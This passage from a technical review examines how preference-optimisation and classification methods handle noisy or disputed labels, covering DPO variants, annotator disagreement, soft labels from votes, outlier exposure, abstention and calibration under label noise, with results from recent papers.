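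Suppose everyone prefers one kind of answer but 10% of the labels are reversed at random. For a model that treats these pairs alike, the average target is 0.9 with plain DPO, 0.82 with cDPO and 1 with rDPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the best margin for plain DPO as log[q/(1 − q)], where q is the share of labels that favour the answer. With q = 0.9, the margin is 2.2. Using cDPO's average target of 0.82 as q gives 1.5, so softening moves the margin further from its value on clean labels. Softening can still help by preventing memorisation.

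Qu and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-2-7B on summaries of online posts and on HH dialogues. They reversed labels at random and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with those from plain DPO on 800 prompts. The table gives each method's wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Labels reversed | cDPO, summaries | rDPO, summaries | cDPO, dialogue | rDPO, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
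| 20% | 14% won, 36% lost | 45% won, 13% lost | 19% won, 39% lost | 45% won, 19% lost |
| 30% | 11% won, 36% lost | 54% won, 12% lost | 14% won, 35% lost | 50% won, 17% lost |
| 40% | 11% won, 26% lost | 52% won, 11% lost | 13% won, 22% lost | 41% won, 19% lost |

Conservative DPO also did badly without added noise in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026). Across three language models and seven sets of test prompts, it beat plain DPO in only 3 of 21 comparisons.

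Qu and colleagues' own method down-weights pairs instead. A small network learns the weights from whether the model's preference between two answers stays the same when the prompt is rephrased. With 20% of the summary labels reversed, the average weight was 0.33 for reversed pairs and 0.72 for the others, and the method beat plain DPO 62% of the time. With 40% of the dialogue labels reversed, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups.

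### A different error rate for each pair

People probably don't make mistakes at random, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate error rate ε_i for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, uses logistic regression to predict ε_i from the lengths of the answers, their probabilities under the language model and their implied scores. It then applies forward correction with that ε_i. FA-DPO first trains the error model for a while, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

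Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is instead. RE-PO first calculates the probability that a recorded label is right:

q_i = (1 − ε_i)p / [(1 − ε_i)p + ε_i(1 − p)]

where 1 − ε_i is the estimated reliability of the person who labelled the pair. This probability becomes the soft target for the chosen answer. RE-PO then updates the annotator's reliability towards the average q_i of that person's labels, and repeats both steps throughout training.

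Forward correction amounts to training on the same soft target, so FA-DPO and RE-PO push the margin equally hard when their values of ε_i and their predictions match. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the margin up when the error rate is 0.1.

| Model's probability for the chosen answer | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO and RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
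| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A label that the model strongly contradicts has little influence on training under FA-DPO and RE-PO, but almost full influence under cDPO. If ε_i rises above 0.5, the training update changes direction. For example, the target is 0.2 when ε_i = 0.8 and p = 0.5, so FA-DPO and RE-PO can reverse labels like those in the weakest group of HH-RLHF. Because both methods depend on the model's current prediction, they can also reinforce its mistakes.

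Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI ratings rather than from people. They measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly and how often its answers beat those of the model before preference training. They compared FA-DPO with methods including ROPO, which combines filtering with a loss that limits the influence of uncertain pairs.

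| Training | Accuracy, 0% reversed | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% reversed | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.22% | 58.63% | 51.87% | 67.00% | 56.35% | 64.35% |
| cDPO | 67.20% | 59.00% | 53.93% | 66.65% | 66.05% | 67.05% |
| rDPO | 70.13% | 61.70% | 47.67% | 65.60% | 54.85% | 57.80% |
| ROPO | 70.75% | 58.93% | 54.07% | 66.80% | 65.55% | 67.25% |
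| FA-DPO | 73.05% | 69.77% | 70.77% | 66.85% | 66.90% | 69.80% |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly fell as the noise rose, but the test suited it. The researchers chose which labels to reverse using the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits, and reversed every pair whose predicted error rate was above 0.8. Real annotators' mistakes would be much harder to predict. The answers themselves also improved much less than the accuracy did.

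The win rates for cDPO and rDPO are the reverse of what Qu and colleagues found, and the type of noise may explain this. rDPO assumes that errors are spread evenly. When errors concentrate on certain kinds of pair, most labels for those pairs are wrong, and its target above 1 pushes the model even harder in the wrong direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because on another dataset, HH-Golden, rDPO had a higher win rate than cDPO at three of the four noise levels.

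Cao and colleagues added no noise in their main tests, which compared RE-PO with label smoothing on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. RE-PO had a higher win rate than smoothing, after adjusting for answer length, in six of eight combinations of language model and training loss. Smoothing did better than hard labels in four of the eight combinations and worse in the other four.

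RE-PO's largest gain was for Mistral-7B with DPO, which scored 28.5% with hard labels, 28.1% with Robust DPO, 29.7% with smoothing and 35.5% with RE-PO. RE-PO started with a label reliability of 0.9, and changing this value or the speed of the updates lowered its score to between 30.1% and 33.4%. Some of the seven-point gain may come from well-chosen settings, although every setting tested beat hard labels.

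Deng and colleagues set ε_i from a reward signal read from the language model's internal activations. In safety training for Llama-2-7B, unsafe answers averaged 21.4% with these soft targets and 22.8% with ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by the same signal. Their formula, as printed, sets ε_i to the confidence that the chosen answer is better, which would reverse the most reliable labels, so they presumably meant one minus that confidence.

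### Treating some pairs as ties

A pair with two equally good answers has no correct direction, so neither the recorded label nor its reverse is right. PLC-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, therefore gives each pair three weights, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. It calculates them from z, the pair's margin after subtracting the running average and dividing by the running standard deviation. Each weight is proportional to a starting value multiplied by

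exp(z/τ_dir) for clean, exp(−z/τ_dir) for flipped, and exp(−|z|/τ_tie) for a tie

where the constants τ_dir and τ_tie control how quickly the weights change. With equal starting values and both constants at 1, z = 2 gives weights of 0.96 for clean and 0.02 for each of the others, while z = 0 gives a third to each.

The clean and flipped weights together act like a soft label. The tie weight adds a loss that pulls the margin towards zero more strongly than a target of 0.5 would. At a margin of 1, the pull is 0.73, compared with 0.23. The method starts with ordinary DPO, then mixes in the new loss according to how clearly one of the three weights dominates.

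Because z is relative to the average, a pair can look suspicious just because the model's confidence in it is lower than for most other pairs. When Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of labels, the average flipped weight was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the rest. About 62% of the total flipped weight still fell on the untouched pairs, because there were four times as many of them. Some of the untouched labels may already have been wrong, since an independent reward model's scores contradicted 23% of the labels in a clean sample.

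The full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with plain DPO across four sets of test prompts. The average fell to 57.6% without the option to treat pairs as ties, and to 51.6% without the option to flip labels. A version that only down-weighted uncertain pairs won 53.4%. Flipping labels therefore contributed more than treating pairs as ties, which fits the finding that the weakest HH-RLHF labels are usually backwards.

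Ties matter more when the data contain many of them. After the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of its comparisons with plain DPO trained on the same data, and RE-PO won 51.6%.

### Comparisons with filters

Cho and colleagues also compared PLC-DPO with ROPO, which filters out some pairs. The table shows average win rates against plain DPO trained on the same data, for two preference datasets. Each average covers three sets of test prompts.

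| Preference data | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, no added flips | 46.0% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
| Nectar, 20% flipped | 49.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar, 30% flipped | 55.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| ORPO-mix, no added flips | 49.2% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flipped | 49.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flipped | 49.8% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

With many flipped labels, ROPO and PLC-DPO did about equally well. On Nectar without added flips, ROPO did much worse than plain DPO, while PLC-DPO matched it. This suggests that correcting labels is safer than filtering when most are already right, but ROPO also changes the loss, so its filter may not be the cause of the poor result. The paper also reports results for rDPO but cites a study of answer length for it, so those figures may not describe robust DPO.

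Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found a clearer advantage for filtering. They train two reward models together, and in each batch, each model picks the lowest-loss pairs for the other to train on. Both train on the data in order from easy to hard. The filter dropped 20% of pairs in the first two columns below and 30% in the last. The figures are average accuracies over five tests.

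| Reward model | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Target from cDPO | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Loss from rDPO | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| Two models filtering for each other | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

The filter dropped only 30% of pairs, so at 40% noise at least one in seven of the remaining labels was wrong, yet it still did better than the other methods. Some of its lead came from training two models and ordering the data. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, the full method scored 74.4% at this noise level. A single model that filtered its own data scored 67.6%, compared with 64.4% for hard labels, 62.8% for rDPO and 57.2% for cDPO.

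The study did not test softening each pair by a different amount, so it shows that a good filter can beat a fixed correction, but not that deleting pairs is better than softening each by the right amount.

### When annotators want different things

FA-DPO and RE-PO assume that there is a true preference behind each label, which the label may record incorrectly. But annotators can also disagree because they have different values. One may prefer a brief answer and another a thorough one, or they may weigh the harm and usefulness of answering a risky request differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites evidence that only a minority of disagreements come from error alone.

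Suppose 70% of annotators prefer brief answers and 30% prefer thorough ones. When several people label each pair, a target of 0.7 for the brief answer records this split, which a hard label from the majority vote would lose. With one label per pair, hard labels still average 0.7 across pairs that the model treats alike, while cDPO with ε = 0.1 lowers the average to 0.66. A filter that deletes the minority's labels raises the average to 1, which teaches the model that everyone prefers brief answers.

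Estimating each annotator's reliability can have the same effect as deletion. Suppose RE-PO starts with a reliability of 0.9 for everyone, the annotators label only pairs of this kind, and the model fits its targets fully in each round. The model's probability for the brief answer rises from 0.70 to 0.73, 0.81, 0.92 and 0.99 over four rounds. The estimated reliability of the people who prefer thorough answers falls to 0.03, so the method reverses their labels. In practice, the change would be slower, and these annotators' estimated reliability would stay higher if they agreed with the majority on other questions.

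Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. It estimated that most of them were highly reliable and some were much less so. Mistral-7B's adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.8% with plain DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. But the estimated reliability can't distinguish careless annotators from those with unusual values, and a benchmark judged by a single language model doesn't show whether the trained models still reflect the minority's preferences.

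PLC-DPO's tie weight responds only slightly to disagreement. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for pairs on which the annotators agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they were divided, and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called equal. It is also wrong to treat a 70–30 split as a tie, because most people do prefer one answer and the accurate margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Even an accurate soft label does not make the language model's answers match the annotators' split. Under the DPO formula, with a margin of 0.85 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the brief answer over the thorough one by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would almost always give the brief one afterward. A larger β makes the multiplier smaller, and with β = 1 the odds would match the 70–30 split.

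## Does softening make a model less confident on unreliable inputs, and only there?

A trained classifier predicts from the input alone, without any record of who labelled the training examples or how much anyone trusted them. It can therefore be less confident on unreliable inputs only if something in those inputs shows that they are unreliable.

Suppose all the labels in a training set of photographs are correct, but a fifth of the photographs are blurred. We set the target for the labelled class to 0.6 on the blurred photographs and 1 on the sharp ones. The model can learn both targets because blur is visible. Now suppose every photograph is sharp, but a careless annotator labelled a random fifth of them, and we soften those labels to 0.6. The photographs don't show who labelled them, so a model that treats similar photographs alike learns the average target for all of them, which is 0.8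 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

| Examples treated as doubtful | Confidence after softening to 0.6 | Confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The blurred fifth | 1 on sharp photographs, 0.6 on blurred ones | 1 on sharp photographs, untrained on blurred ones |
| The careless annotator's fifth | 0.92 on all photographs | 1 on all photographs |

Many real cases lie in between. In this example, confidence on any kind of photograph falls by 0.4 times the share of such photographs with softened labels. If the careless annotator had labelled 80% of the night scenes and 5% of the daytime ones, the model would learn a confidence of 0.68 for night scenes and 0.98 for daytime ones. Lower confidence is useful when the input itself is degraded or ambiguous, but a clear night scene is no harder to recognise just because someone labelled similar ones carelessly.

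Deleting noisy examples leaves a model untrained in how confident to be on similar inputs, and networks are often confident on inputs unlike any they trained on. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a small image network to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, then showed it cars and flowers. The network was more confident on a random leaf than on a random car only 48% of the time, and more confident on a random leaf than on a random flower only 42% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about deletion, because a blurred leaf is much closer to the training data than a car is.

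### Training on annotators' votes

Ambiguity is often visible in the input, so votes from several annotators should make good soft targets. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared these targets with majority-vote labels on three datasets, training only a small classifier on frozen features from a larger model. They measured how far the model's prediction p was from the annotators' distribution h using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_k h(k) log[h(k)/p(k)], which is zero when the two match. They also measured the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes. This correlation is high if the model is uncertain about the same items as the annotators.

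| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, votes | KL, majority label | KL, votes | Increase in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.75% | 55.30% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 119% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.00% | 51.98% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10H, many ambiguous pictures | 50 | 78.51% | 78.14% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 40% |

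The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its own figures show a reduction that large only on the image dataset. The reductions on the two text datasets are 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. The average increase in entropy correlation does match the reported 61%, but it depends heavily on ChaosNLI, where the correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284, which is still weak.

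The only baseline was the majority label, which discards every minority vote. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so training on each vote as a separate hard label would give the same average loss as training on the distribution of votes. The comparison therefore shows that discarding votes is harmful, but not whether ordinary label smoothing would have worked as well.

Kohli (2026) added that comparison in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on ChaosNLI with majority labels, with labels smoothed by five different amounts, and with the annotators' votes. The last two columns of the table give the KL divergence for the third of test items where annotators agreed most and the third where they agreed least.

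| Target | Accuracy | Entropy correlation | KL, clearest third | KL, most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.487 | 0.158 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.446 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
| Votes | 77.8% | 0.643 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

With α = 0.5, smoothing matched people slightly better than the votes did on the most disputed items, but it more than doubled the divergence on the clear ones. None of the five amounts noticeably improved the entropy correlation, because smoothing gives every item's target the same entropy, so the targets don't show which items are ambiguous. Rescaling the smoothed model's confidence after training didn't help either. When Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20, the correlation was 0.577 with votes and at most 0.417 with smoothing.

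Even a few votes per item help. In a separate set of runs, the entropy correlation rose from 0.482 with majority labels to 0.569 with three votes, 0.633 with 20 and 0.652 with 100. Three votes brought 81% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of that in entropy correlation, because it takes more votes to tell a disputed item from a clear one than to find the most popular answer.

### Information or regularisation?

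Soft targets could help by marking which inputs are doubtful, or only by making overfitting harder. Collecting new votes also corrects some wrong labels, and the resulting improvement could be mistaken for a benefit of softening.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the effect of correcting labels from that of softening them. In the study, 480 people relabeled images from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of artificial blends of two digits with soft labels generated by a model. About six people per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. The majority of the new answers differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blends.

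The researchers trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table gives results for LeNet, a small image network, on test images with the new labels. The accuracy columns show the gain from replacing the original labels with the new majority labels, and the further gain from using soft labels.

| Test images | Accuracy gain from relabelling | Further gain from soft labels | KL, majority label | KL, soft label |
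|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agreed | −0.4 points | +1.6 points | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | −0.2 points | +2.9 points | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Blends, annotators agreed | +14.8 points | +4.0 points | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Blends, annotators disagreed | +4.4 points | +4.4 points | 0.905 | 0.479 |

Soft labels brought LeNet's predictions much closer to the human ones on disputed images and hardly changed them on the others. During the last epochs of training on the blends, when annotators agreed, the average probability of the correct class was 0.92 with majority labels and 0.89 with soft labels. When they disagreed, it was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.61 with soft labels. This is close to the intended effect of softening, though the networks were small and the images were all digits.

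Pavlovic and colleagues describe human soft labels as a regulariser, but regularisation alone can't explain why the effect was concentrated on disputed images. The model-generated labels were soft too, yet they did little to make networks less confident on the images people were unsure about. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation between its confidence on the blends and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the generated ones. These correlations come from the end of training, so they may partly reflect how closely the network had fitted its targets. The generated labels also often favoured a different digit from the one people chose, so they are an imperfect test of softness alone.

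Together with Kohli's results, this suggests that the two benefits have different sources. In Kohli's test, votes and heavy smoothing gave almost the same accuracy, so general regularisation could explain any gain in accuracy. But only the model trained on votes learned which items were doubtful.

### Softening by the strength of the features

Most datasets have one label per example, so several methods try to infer doubt from the model instead. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, use the strength of an input's features, which they measure by adding up the absolute values in the network's last layer before the classifier. An easily recognised digit activates these features strongly, and a poor image activates them weakly. The formula for the softening amount has the same form as SmoothOperator's:

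α_i = 2α / [1 + exp(−βψγ)]

Here γ is the feature strength in standard deviations above or below the running average, and β controls the sensitivity. A small extra network sets ψ to +1 if it classifies the model as overconfident on the example, and to −1 if it classifies the model as underconfident.

With ψ = +1, the setting meant to reduce overconfidence, FedLAS softens the clearest inputs most. If α = 0.05 and β = 4, an example one standard deviation above average in clarity gets a softening amount of 0.098, and one equally far below gets 0.002. Setting ψ = −1 reverses the order. The aim is to correct the model's confidence rather than to give poor images softer labels.

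The calibration results were mixed. Compared with ordinary smoothing, FedLAS lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 0.036 to 0.013, but raised the ECE of a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 from 0.061 to 0.075. It also lowered the ECE of a vision transformer from 0.054 to 0.029 on pictures of birds and from 0.205 to 0.124 on pictures of aircraft, although each of these two results comes from a single run.

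Bahavan and colleagues did not report confidence separately for clear and poor images, but they tested whether it distinguishes familiar images from those of another dataset. Confidence did this less well with ordinary smoothing than with hard labels, and FedLAS made up part of the difference.

### Inputs outside all the classes

When an input belongs to none of the classes, any confident prediction is wrong. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) therefore deliberately adds such inputs to the training set. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on labelled examples plus λ times the cross-entropy between the prediction on an outlier and the uniform distribution. In the report's notation, outliers have α_i = 1 and weight λ. The outliers usually look different from the labelled examples, so the model can learn to be uncertain about them without losing confidence elsewhere. This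 uncertainty is meant to carry over to new kinds of outlier.

Shah tested this by fine-tuning the apple-leaf network with 1,600 unrelated photographs as outliers. The AUC in the table measures how well each method separates unrelated pictures from leaves. The cars, textures and flowers come from datasets the network had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy on leaves | AUC, cars | AUC, textures | AUC, flowers |
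|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Outliers as a sixth class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Uniform targets greatly improved detection without reducing accuracy on leaves. But flowers, the non-leaf inputs most like leaves, remained difficult to detect. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate for flowers was 85% with uniform targets, compared with 21% with the energy-based method.

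That method scores an input by its energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k), and trains the network to give outliers higher energy than leaves. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so (5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0) both produce a uniform prediction, but their energies are −6.1 and −1.1. Energy can therefore distinguish an input that strongly resembles several classes from one that resembles none, which a uniform target can't do.

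Shah leaves the sixth class out of the comparison because it relies on labelled outliers, but outlier exposure used the same 1,600 photographs and also treated them as outliers. The sixth-class network trained from a different starting point with a different loss, so the target alone may not explain the gap. But when we know a picture belongs to none of the classes, an explicit "none of these" label may well be better than a softened one.

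Much of the recent work on outlier exposure no longer relies on uniform predictions. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a network so that the features of familiar inputs and outliers vary along different directions. They then detect outliers by checking which set of directions better reconstructs an input's features.

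### Lower confidence, calibration and abstention

A model can become less confident on unreliable inputs and still have the wrong level of confidence. If it learns a confidence of 0.6 on blurred photographs, it is underconfident by 0.25 when it gets 85% of them right, and still overconfident by 0.15 when it gets only 45% right. The target has to match how often the model is right, and a measure of blur doesn't provide that number. Bahavan and colleagues found that ordinary smoothing reduced overconfidence but substantially increased underconfidence.

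The answer also depends on whether calibration is measured against the majority label or the full vote distribution. Suppose annotators split 62–25–13 over three answers on every item in a group, and the model predicts exactly those probabilities. Measured against the majority label, the model is always right but only 0.62 confident, a gap of 0.38 between accuracy and confidence. Kohli found that training on votes raised the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.036 to 0.098 but lowered the calibration error measured against the full vote distribution from 0.090 to 0.031.

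A system that abstains passes its least confident predictions to a person, so its wrong predictions should have lower confidence than its correct ones. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence would change the calibration but not this ranking.

Uniform smoothing can damage this ranking. As Xia and colleagues show, it adds a downward push to the logit of the predicted class equal to

α(c − 1/K)

where c is the true probability that the prediction is right. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 when c is 0.95 but only 0.04 when c is 0.4. If the model was equally confident in both predictions, smoothing lowers the better one more. A model that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would keep the right order, so the harm comes from inputs that the model fits poorly.

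Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on photographs, then tested it on a mixture of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. They then looked at the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence.

| Training | Sketches among the most confident 10% | Error rate, photographs | Error rate, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
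| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The overall error rate in this most confident group rose from 1.8% with hard labels to 10.0% with α = 0.3. Smoothing improved accuracy over the whole mixture but made the network relatively more confident on the unfamiliar sketches. On ImageNet alone, a user would have had to reject nearly all the smoothed models' predictions to keep the error rate within 1%.

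Much of this damage can be reversed after training. When a smoothed model is equally confident in a correct and an incorrect prediction, the incorrect one tends to have the larger top logit. Xia and colleagues therefore rank predictions by the top logit divided by the overall size of the logits, which penalizes predictions with large logits. This greatly improved abstention for smoothed models but made little difference for models trained on hard labels.

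Softening each label by a different amount could avoid the problem if the quality score is good. A sharp photograph with α_i = 0.05 and c = 0.95 gets a push of about 0.05, while a blurred one with α_i = 0.5 and c = 0.6 gets a push of 0.3, so its prediction falls further. With a poor score, the softening could just as easily make the ranking worse. Xia and colleagues tested only uniform smoothing.

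### Measuring calibration with noisy labels

Measuring calibration also requires labels, which may be as unreliable as the training labels. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) finds that methods for calibrating a trained network are more sensitive to wrong labels than training is.

Suppose there are two classes, annotators mislabel 20% of the test examples in each class, and a perfectly calibrated model gives a group of inputs a probability of 0.9 for "positive". The share of positive labels in this group is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the model looks overconfident by 0.16. Label smoothing with α = 0.4 would lower its prediction from 0.9 to 0.74. The smoothed model would then look perfectly calibrated on the noisy labels, so an experimenter who chose α this way would be fitting the model to the annotators' error rate.

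Hanada and Futami (2026) explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that collecting more test examples doesn't remove this bias, and that taking a majority vote may not either. With three such annotators per example, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time and the share of positive labels is 0.82, so the model still looks overconfident by 0.08.

Their correction replaces each test label A, which is 0 or 1, with

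U = (A − a) / (b − a)

where a is the probability that the annotator answers "positive" when the truth is negative, and b the probability when the truth is positive. In the example, a positive label becomes 1.33 and a negative one −0.33, and their average is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9, as it should be. This is the same arithmetic as backward correction in training. The values of a and b can be estimated without clean labels from three or more annotators, or from two if the share of true positives differs between inputs with high and low scores.

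In experiments with partly simulated data, the corrected ECE closely followed the ECE measured on clean labels. But Hanada and Futami assume that the annotators make mistakes independently and that, within each true class, their error rates don't vary with the model's score. Degraded inputs probably break the second assumption, because blur can make the model less certain and the annotators less accurate.

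*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's confidence without estimating error rates. It fits a curve from the model's scores to the noisy labels, giving less weight to labels that strongly disagree with the model's predictions. The paper tests this with random forests on nine small two-class datasets, using noisy labels for training and calibration and clean labels for the final test. The table gives the ECE.

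| Wrong labels | No adjustment | Curve with equal weights | LWCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

Deleting the suspect labels before fitting the curve gave an ECE of 0.125 averaged over all noise levels, close to LWCAL's 0.113. But deletion raised the cross-entropy on clean test labels from 0.438 without any adjustment to 0.487, while LWCAL lowered it to 0.409. The labels left after deletion probably mostly agreed with the model, which would have made the curve more confident and increased the cross-entropy from each remaining mistake.

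Like label correction in training, LWCAL relies on the model being right more often than the labels it contradicts, and at 40% noise it did more harm than good. It also made the ranking slightly worse, lowering the AUC from 0.900 to 0.891. When Liu and colleagues fitted the ordinary curve to clean calibration labels instead, the ECE was 0.057, half of LWCAL's average.
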